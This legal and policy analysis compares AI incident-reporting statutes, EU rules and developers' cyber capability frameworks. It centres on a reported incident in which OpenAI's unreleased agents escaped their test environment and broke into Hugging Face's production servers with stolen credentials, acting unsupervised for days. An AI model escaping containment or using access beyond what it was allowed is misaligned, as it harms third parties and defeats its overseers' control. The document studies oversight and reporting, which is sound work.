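The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. Indirect involvement counts, and it is enough to suspect that a causal link is reasonably likely. Suppose a gang asks a model to write malware and then uses the malware by hand to break into a bank. If the developer later finds the conversation and recognizes the code from news reports, it probably has five days to report. Under the state acts, the cyberattack clause probably would not cover the attack because of the gang's role, so the developer would have no duty to report it as a catastrophe.

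A developer can file the initial report before finishing its investigation. The report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events, as far as the developer knows them. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Samwald and colleagues specify that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a developer's lawyers to delay.

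The five-day deadline fits the Hugging Face attack best. The Code does not define a "serious" breach, but agents entering another company's production servers with stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability would be one in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. The two-day deadline is harder to trigger because the disruption must be irreversible. If an attack shut down a power grid for three days and the grid then recovered, the disruption might not count, but the attack would still be a serious cybersecurity breach.

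OpenAI could object that the attack was not a "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act limits that term to incidents with one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach is not on the list, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. On this reading, the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of those results.

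That reading is possible but fits the Code poorly. Measure 9.3 names cyberattacks and stolen weights, and the Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the goal of managing systemic risk. Many breaches would meet the Act's definition anyway, because they expose personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right under EU law. The objection would matter most if the European Commission tried to fine a company under the Act for failing to report.

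### A model that is not yet on the market

A second difficulty is that OpenAI had not released the prototype. The Code's wording suggests that the prototype is still covered. Signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before a model goes on the market. The glossary's definition of a model generally includes the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards.

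Article 2(8) of the AI Act, however, excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that its legal duty to report cannot begin until then, whatever it promised in a voluntary code.

The result depends on which models took part. If one was a version of a product that OpenAI already sold in the EU, the Code's deadlines would apply, because turning off its safeguards for a test would not make it a different model. If only the prototype had been involved, OpenAI would still have had a commitment under the Code, but the Commission would have had a weaker legal basis for enforcing it. SB 53 avoids this problem because it binds a developer from the start of training and California's report form expressly covers internal use.

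### Much lower figures in EU cybersecurity law

The EU sets numerical thresholds for reporting cyberattacks in a different law. The NIS2 Directive requires operators of important services to report significant incidents, and the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets the figures for digital businesses such as cloud providers, data centres and online marketplaces. The attacked company must report whether or not the attacker used AI.

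An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. The threshold for a company with a turnover of €4 million is therefore €200,000. Other triggers include one death, considerable damage to one person's health and the theft of trade secrets. A successful and apparently malicious break-in also counts if it could cause severe operational disruption. For a cloud provider, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes is enough.

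| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | NIS2 implementing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | the AI developer | the attacked company |
| Financial trigger | more than $1 billion of property damage or loss | more than €500,000 or 5% of turnover |
| Casualty trigger | one death or injury, for stolen weights or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 people | one death or considerable damage to one person's health |
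| Is possible harm enough? | only for the deception kind | yes |
| First deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if life is in danger | early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours |

Ignoring the exchange rate, the states' financial figure is 2,000 times the European one. Unlike the state acts, the regulation also addresses lost revenue, which its recitals include in financial loss, and repeated incidents. If a company suffers at least two incidents within six months from the same apparent cause, they count as one when their combined loss exceeds the financial limit.

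Hugging Face may be a cloud provider under these rules, and if so, it probably had to report the break-in to a national authority. But it could not have explained in such a report how the agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment, because it did not know whose agents they were. Only the developer has information about the escape, so victims' reports are a poor substitute for developers'.

The NIS2 thresholds can be low because reporting is a relatively small burden on a company. The same is true under SB 53, which requires a short statement that the state keeps confidential. California could therefore keep $1 billion as the threshold for assessing catastrophic risk and still require companies to report any unauthorized break-in by a frontier model. Regulators would receive more reports of minor events, but they would not have to rely on companies to report the important ones voluntarily.

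### Proposals since the attack

OpenAI called for changes to SB 53 in August 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted a company post that proposed monitoring models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI described these as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description has no casualty or dollar figure and would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. However, OpenAI proposed a duty to monitor, and the quoted passages do not mention reporting to the state.

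At the August hearing, Snow said his office was still evaluating SB 53's thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. Guru asked whether the law's computing threshold of 10^26 operations was still right now that less capable models were also doing dangerous things. Lowering it would bring more models under the law but would not loosen the criteria for reporting a break-in without injuries.

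On 4 September, Wiener, Alex Bores (who wrote the New York law) and Daniel Didech (who wrote the Illinois law) called on AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. KTVU reported that they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action. The pact would not change the definition of a critical safety incident.

None of these proposals was a bill, and neither California nor New York appears to have changed its reporting triggers since the attack. California's two-year legislative session closed to new legislation on 31 August, so a new bill had to wait for the session that begins in December 2026. The yearly review by the state's Department of Technology does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's new office may be able to add reporting requirements sooner, from January 2027.

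## What developers' cyber capability levels measure

A developer usually rates a model's hacking skill before anyone has used the model in an attack, and assigns it a capability level defined in the company's own safety framework. Most of these levels describe what a model can do to computer systems. Some frameworks also give figures for deaths or dollar losses, but these are separate from the tests that decide a model's level. OpenAI's main figures are far higher than those in the statutes.

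Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its member companies treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also acknowledged that thresholds for these threats are hard to set and evaluate.

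### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber capability levels. A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. For example, if a model lets a gang's five hackers attack 200 companies a month instead of ten, it has removed a bottleneck even if no single attack does more damage than before.

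A model can also reach Critical in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks for them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". "Severity" refers to how serious a software flaw is, not how much a victim would lose.

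OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and before large-scale internal use it must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. It must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the two levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* describes that rating in terms that match the 2025 definition.

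A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. It has three cyber tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Tier 2 is close to High, but adds that the model gives substantial uplift to small organizations. Tier 1 covers models that provide no more help than public resources, and models that give "material technical assistance" to live operations using known methods. OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include coordinated campaigns against several organizations, so a model in the lowest tier can still be useful to attackers.

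### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic also separates its voluntary policy from its legal compliance. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July. The policy relies on published safety goals and risk reports, some of which outside reviewers check. In its notes on revisions up to May 2026, Anthropic (2026) discusses thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but not for cyberattacks.

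The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic publishes to meet SB 53 and other laws, covers cyber offence. Anthropic says the framework uses tiers to evaluate models' capabilities in each risk category. Anthropic's announcement of the framework does not define the cyber tiers or give a harm figure for them.

In a June 2026 proposal for legislation, Anthropic listed offensive cyber operations among four categories of catastrophic risk that it said the rules should prioritize. The lack of a cyber threshold in its voluntary policy is therefore not evidence that the company considers the risk small.

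### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the versions these three companies were using in late 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) had one cyber level. A model reached that level if it gave attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. The level's wording did not quantify "severe".

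Meta's Frontier AI Framework 1.1 rated a model by how much it contributed to any of three outcomes. The first was the automated compromise of a company network protected to best-practice standards. The second was the automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders could fix them. The third was widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. A model was rated High if it gave significant uplift towards one of these outcomes, and Critical if it uniquely enabled one.

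xAI did use casualty and dollar figures. Its draft framework of February 2025 focused on requests with a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. The figures applied to what a user asked for, not to how skilled the model was. The August 2025 version set a measurable limit of a different kind, under which a deployed model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. That limit tests how well a model refuses, so a very capable model could meet it.

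The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all three companies had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, so this 2025 wording may be outdated.

### Tasks, uplift, autonomy and expected harm

Developers' cyber capability levels draw on four measures: the tasks a model can complete, how much it helps an attacker, how much it can do without a person, and the harm that would probably follow. OpenAI's High level combines tasks with help to attackers, and its Critical level combines tasks with autonomy. Google DeepMind's level combined help to attackers with expected harm, which a hacking test alone cannot measure.

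| Level | Wording, in brief | Unit | Main test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | automates attacks on fairly well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | tasks and scale of operations | automated hacking tests, then expert judgement | safeguards before release and large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI Critical | exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or runs novel attacks from a general goal | tasks done without human help | automated hacking tests, then expert judgement | halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
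| Anthropic's SB 53 framework | tiers for cyber offence | model capabilities | capability evaluations | mitigations |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | uplift and expected harm | hacking challenges with an alert threshold | a documented safety case before release |
| Meta, 2025 | significant uplift towards a listed outcome (High), or uniquely enabling one (Critical) | uplift towards an outcome | threat modelling and expert testing | no release at High; development stops at Critical |
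| xAI, 2025 | requests that risk mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | harm from a request; share of restricted requests answered | tests of refusals | refusals and filters |

The Preparedness Framework also has a separate category for autonomy. OpenAI defines "Long-range Autonomy" as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a cyberattack, for example, "without being directed by a human". This is the framework's closest equivalent to the state laws' oversight condition, but OpenAI classes it as a research category, so it has no High or Critical threshold.

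This division has already caused a dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI argued that a High cyber model needs the safeguards against misbehaviour only if it also has long-range autonomy. The framework's text gives each side some support. It lists those safeguards without that condition, but its description of the associated risk mentions the two abilities together.

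Uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if it could lead to a result that people could not achieve with the tools available in about 2021 and no frontier AI. A rival's release of a new model does not change that baseline, but if the model is equally capable and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. To do so, it must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and stay more protective than the rival. The EU's AI Office accepts such marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional cases.

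### How a developer assigns a level

OpenAI begins with automated tests, and for each one it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability level. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to do the same.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached the level, or ask for more evidence, such as attack exercises by human experts or tests by outsiders. It then recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the result as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so two committees could reach different conclusions from the same scores.

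On some tests, a low score can help show that a model has not reached a capability level, but a high score does not prove that it has. For example, a model might solve most practice puzzles in which the designer has planted a flaw, and still fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and shut it out.

Capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text, show how quickly such scores can rise. GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). This near tripling does not mean that likely damage also tripled, because the practice systems held nothing of value.

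The amount of effort that testers put in also affects the score. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and counting the best one. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

A tester who allowed one attempt would report 20%, but an attacker could keep trying. This is one reason OpenAI treats a test result as the minimum a model can do.

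When the evidence is unclear, a developer can assign the higher level as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI applied stricter controls to its Astra model because it could not rule out the Critical level, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These interim controls included monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company confirmed the level after further tests.

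Rating a model High as a precaution avoids leaving a dangerous model with too little protection in the meantime. It also makes the label less informative, because one model may be rated High after breaking into a realistic network and another because its tests were not hard enough to rule out High capability. Anthropic has had a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. It wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

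The level describes what a model can do before safeguards are added. If OpenAI adds filters that block nearly every hacking request, a Critical model remains Critical, even though misuse becomes less likely. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and separate reviews for training, internal use and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that these reviews consider the model and its protections together.

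Outside assessments suggest that the frameworks are still weak tools for managing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the largest developers' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

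### A worked case with an eight-hour threshold

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) defines its cyber threshold more precisely than any of the companies above. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. METR does not present the framework as state of the art or as enough to make risks acceptable.

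The first cyber tier covers a model that can carry out damaging attacks on its own, at a cost similar to or lower than that of hiring human experts. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

To apply this test, a developer could collect challenges of different lengths and time a group of experts on each one. If the middle expert needs eight hours, the challenge counts as eight hours long. The developer then runs the model many times and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the challenge. One simple version is:

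P(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here t is the time the expert needs, and h is the challenge length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is eight hours, the model solves about 89% of one-hour challenges, 50% of eight-hour challenges and 17% of 40-hour challenges. Real models may follow a steeper or flatter curve, but the threshold depends only on where the curve crosses 50%.

The test's inputs are hours of human work and a record of successes and failures, and its output is another number of hours. It does not measure deaths or damage. Breaking into a museum's ticket system and breaking into software shared by 500 hospitals might each take an expert eight hours. The model would get the same credit for both, although only the second attack could plausibly harm more than 50 people.

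The chance of a disaster depends on how many targets an attacker can try and how many steps the attack needs, so a 50% success rate does not mean a 50% chance of a disaster. An attacker who tries the same method on 100 similar companies might break into about 50 of them. An attack that needs three eight-hour steps in a row would succeed only about 12.5% of the time, if the steps are independent and the model gets one attempt at each.

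The cost mentioned in the tier's description is the attacker's. If an expert charges $150 an hour, an eight-hour job costs $1,200. If each attempt by the model costs $200 and half succeed, a success costs $400 on average, a third of the expert's price. That lower cost doesn't indicate whether the victim would lose $10,000 or $2 billion. The eight-hour test also leaves out the cost condition, so a model whose solutions cost $5,000 each would pass it without matching the tier's description.

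The August 2025 version had only this tier. In November, METR added a second tier for campaigns lasting several days. A model reaches it when it solves 40-hour challenges with the same reliability.

| METR's example | Unit | Test | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | eight hours of expert work | 50% success on hacking challenges | protection against theft by most attackers, identity checks for advanced hacking functions, monitoring for misuse |
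| Tier 2 | 40 hours of expert work | 50% success on hacking challenges | protection against theft by states, isolated test systems, access only for highly vetted users |

METR's document gives a harm figure for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The chemical and biological tier covers a model that significantly improves non-experts' chances with weapons capable of causing more than 100 deaths. Even for that tier, the practical test is whether a model performs as well on biology benchmarks as earlier models whose developers had taken precautions. The test does not involve estimating expected deaths.

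The hours are still useful because a developer can measure them before release, compare successive models and prepare safeguards before a model reaches the next tier. Two companies that used the same challenges could also compare their results, which is harder when a level depends on a phrase such as "reasonably hardened targets".

### Developers' harm figures and the statutory ones

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which a footnote defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, these minimums are about 40 and 200 times the state thresholds. NotPetya's estimated cost of $10 billion is ten times the states' dollar threshold but a twentieth of the $200 billion minimum.

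| Document | People | Money | Compared with the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion of property damage or loss | |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | far higher |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | more than 50 killed | $1 billion of property damage or loss | nearly the same, without injuries |
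| xAI's draft, February 2025 | more than 100 killed | over $1 billion of damage | higher for people |
| METR's example, chemical and biological tier | more than 100 killed | none | higher for people |
| METR's example, cyber tiers | none | none | no figure to compare |

OpenAI's definition is broader than the law in two ways. Economic damage includes lost production, which probably does not count as property loss under the state acts. The footnote also does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so a wave of separate attacks could qualify.

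The company says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but an unsupervised attack that destroyed $20 billion of property would be 20 times the legal threshold and still be less than the harm the framework is designed around.

The Frontier Governance Framework largely closes this gap for legal purposes. Its definition of systemic risk covers a model's material contribution to a single incident with "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion of property damage or loss. The definition omits serious injuries, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the statutory figure but not OpenAI's shortened version. This may have little legal effect, since OpenAI also states that the document covers catastrophic risks as California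 defines them. But it could still matter if an employee used the shortened version to assess an attack on hospitals, where injuries may greatly outnumber deaths.

Even in this document, none of OpenAI's three cyber tiers begins at a stated number of deaths or dollars, although the company says that it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. A finding that a model poses no risk of "severe harm" therefore cannot replace the separate assessment that SB 53 requires.

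## Whether a capability level is evidence of catastrophic risk under the statutes

A developer that rates a model High or Critical for hacking accepts that the model could do serious harm, but this is a weaker claim than saying the model poses a catastrophic risk under state law. Section 22757.12(a)(2) of California's Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, connects the two by requiring each large frontier developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" (as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

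The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats that phrase but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" its thresholds, while California only requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. An unexplained threshold such as "reasonably hardened targets" would be easier to challenge in New York.

### What "could pose" means

The acts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, so the disaster is only a possibility. If a model's capabilities "could pose" such a risk, the risk itself is also uncertain. A model might cross the threshold and still turn out, after closer study, to pose no material risk.

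The order of the duties supports this reading. The framework must cover, in order, the thresholds, the safeguards the developer applies "based on the results of assessments", and a review of both before release or extensive internal use. If crossing a threshold settled whether a catastrophic risk existed, there would be little left to decide in that review.

An attorney general could reply that developers choose these thresholds to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a company publishes a threshold to comply with section 22757.12(a)(2) and its model reaches it, the company can hardly claim that the threshold is unrelated to catastrophic risk. That is a good argument, but it proves only that the model's capabilities could pose the risk.

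Which document contains the level also matters. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. It describes the Frontier Governance Framework as meeting baseline legal requirements and the Preparedness Framework as sometimes going beyond them. The High and Critical levels come from the Preparedness Framework, although the Frontier Governance Framework has two tiers that closely follow them.

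### What a published level commits a developer to

The duty to follow the framework applies whether or not anyone is harmed. Suppose a developer promises to give models at its second cyber tier only to users whose identity it has checked, but a configuration error makes one available to everyone for a week. The developer has broken its framework even if no criminal noticed the error. The acts excuse some false statements made in good faith but have no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so it could still be lower for an honest mistake.

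When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The summary can appear in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that developers usually publish with a model. If the framework relies on capability levels to assess catastrophic risk, the public may learn little about that risk beyond the level the developer announces.

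Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. If a company's safety committee concluded that a model had reached High and the company announced that the model had not, the announcement would probably break this rule. The good-faith exception would not protect the company, because it also requires the statement to have been reasonable.

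This rule applies to a company's statements wherever they appear. A developer that puts its strongest promises in a voluntary policy can therefore still break the rule by misrepresenting whether it keeps them. But breaking a voluntary promise doesn't automatically make the promise a false statement, because the company may have meant to keep it when it published the policy.

Developers may remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare a vague public summary with the original test results.

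### How much a level proves

A capability level is most useful for proving that the developer foresaw the danger. After announcing in a system card that a model can automate attacks on well-protected companies, a developer could not credibly say that nobody expected such an attack. California's hearsay rule generally does not exclude a party's own statements when an opponent offers them as evidence, so the Attorney General could rely on the system card in court.

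The developer's conduct can also show that it considered the risk material, since companies rarely delay a model for weeks over a danger they think negligible. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, according to its announcement of the Critical rating.

The table shows how far OpenAI's two levels support each part of the statutory definition for a cyberattack.

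| What the statute requires | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| A foreseeable danger | strong evidence | strong evidence |
| A material risk | some evidence, but no probability | some evidence, but no probability |
| More than 50 casualties or over $1 billion of property loss | weak evidence | some evidence, because the targets may include critical systems |
| A single incident | weak evidence, because the level partly measures the number of attacks | some evidence, if one operation can reach many systems |
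| No meaningful human oversight | some evidence, if the model automates whole operations | strong evidence that the model could work alone |
| A material contribution | strong evidence, if the model carries out the attack | strong evidence, if the model carries out the attack |

A developer has several good arguments against inferring catastrophic risk under the statutes from a capability level. One is that the company may have assigned the level as a precaution. If a company rated ten models High because each had a 20% chance of having the ability, only about two of them would be expected to have it.

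The capability level also describes a model before safeguards, while the statutory risk comes from what the developer does with the model. Safeguards on the public service lower that risk, but they lower it much less if somebody steals the model's weights and runs them elsewhere. The statutory definition includes risk from storing a model, so a developer cannot rely on those safeguards alone.

Another difficulty is that capability tiers can cover human-directed misuse. OpenAI's SB 53 framework defines cyber offence in nearly the same words as the EU Code, which covers "enabling" attacks. A model could reach the second tier by making a five-person gang far more effective, even if the gang supervises every attack, which probably puts those attacks outside the American cyberattack clause.

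OpenAI also splits the American clause between two of its risk categories, placing unsupervised cyberattacks under cyber offence and unsupervised theft and extortion under loss of control. The cyber tier alone therefore does not cover a model that steals $2 billion by impersonating a company director by phone.

A similar mismatch affects the single-incident rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that frontier cyber risk is best assessed through operations or campaigns rather than "discrete actions". A model could therefore deserve a high rating for helping with hundreds of small attacks that each fall far below the legal threshold.

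A low capability level does not prove that a model is safe. OpenAI distinguishes frontier cyber risk from conventional abuse such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware, but the statutory definition covers even a crude unsupervised attack if it causes enough harm.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first accusation under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

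The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests, which were professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on flaws in web applications and operations against a simulated network. It scored 90% on the web application test, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI regards passing all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because the simulated network lacked the monitoring and defences of a well-protected target.

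OpenAI chose these tests after studying past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. It concluded that each incident had required advanced exploits, automation of a whole attack and consistent performance. This gives the level some connection to real damage, but it shows only that the attackers needed those skills, and many skilled attacks do far less harm.

The High rating was therefore weak evidence of a catastrophic risk. But the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, did not need to prove such a risk to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions).

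OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a High model with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that indirect tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

The evidence on long-range autonomy was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computing tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, found that it kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That finding makes it harder to firmly deny that the model has long-range autonomy, although persistence on tasks set by experts does not prove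 that a model could secretly sabotage its developer's research for weeks.

The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, rejected OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous. He also argued that OpenAI had treated uncertainty inconsistently. It had applied the High cyber rating because it could not rule that level out, so in his view it should also have assumed High autonomy until a good test ruled that out.

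OpenAI has an answer to the second point, because its framework sets no High threshold for autonomy. But the argument still has force, because if a safeguard depends on an ability that the company cannot measure well, assuming the ability is absent is the less cautious choice.

OpenAI's description of its monitoring is more damaging. The company reviewed its staff's use of the model only after it happened, and wrote that this would not prevent harm well enough for a "Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the framework did require full safeguards, OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that it already had them, so its defence depends mostly on the requirement not applying.

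A court would have to decide whether to interpret the unclear wording for or against OpenAI. In contract disputes, judges often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But when the state seeks a penalty, courts usually expect the rule to give fair notice of what it forbids. OpenAI wrote this rule and could have clarified it before the release, so the fair-notice argument is weaker than it would be for a rule that a legislature wrote.

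The case could fail on either of two points before a court interpreted the wording. GPT-5.3-Codex might not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. The second point is whether the Frontier Governance Framework was in force in February, which is unclear. If it was, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 required it to follow that document and not the Preparedness Framework. The Attorney General could reply that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", although the company also separates its voluntary commitments from its legal ones.

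The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over the release appears to have followed. Attorney General Rob Bonta's later investigation was about the Hugging Face attack.

### Were the Hugging Face models Critical?

The same dispute returned in July. The attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had treated as High, and a more capable unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that several AI safety experts thought one or both models met the definition of Critical. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating would have required OpenAI to pause development.

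Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading favoured Critical, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. He also saw reason for doubt, because one route to Critical requires attacks that exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in the Hugging Face attack may not have been severe enough. The experts might need to see a model take deep control of an operating system, for example.

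OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical and said it was conducting a review. In September the company said that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical and that Astra had not been involved in the attack. It had therefore not given that rating to the models that broke into Hugging Face.

As this case shows, a model's capability level may be weak evidence about a particular incident. A Critical rating would have strengthened the evidence that the models could cause a disaster, but it would not have made this attack a disaster.

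The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relayed a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, but that claim is too broad if it covers the duty to follow a framework. GPT-5.6 Sol's High rating was supposed to trigger safeguards against misalignment, and its agents had apparently worked alone for days. OpenAI's February argument that the model lacked long-range autonomy would be much harder to make here. If the binding framework required those safeguards and OpenAI lacked them, the company could have broken SB 53 even if it had no duty to report the attack.

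### GPT-6 Astra and two meanings of "severe harm"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

By then OpenAI had direct evidence of the capability, which it had lacked for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into a working attack. Opening a single file in the browser let the model run commands on the computer. Astra also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

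These results still measure which computers a model can break into. A flaw in a popular browser might expose millions of people, which makes a very large incident easier to imagine. The tests did not measure how many of those people an attacker would reach before the browser's maker released a fix, or how much property the victims would lose.

In its announcement, OpenAI said Astra could find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly different from the statutory condition. The operators of the GTG-1002 spying campaign did not guide each step either, but they approved the important ones, which was probably meaningful oversight. The definition of Critical refers to work "without human intervention", which is closer to the statute.

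OpenAI does not mention SB 53 or catastrophic risk in the announcement. It says that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework. That framework uses "severe harm" only for harm far above the legal thresholds, so the announcement does not establish whether Astra poses a catastrophic risk under the statutes.

The Frontier Governance Framework, whose highest cyber tier matches Critical, comes closer to an answer. OpenAI says the framework's tiers describe abilities that could "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm", and the risks of severe harm it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property loss. Together, these passages imply that a Critical model has abilities that, by OpenAI's account, could raise the risk of a disaster at about the legal thresholds.

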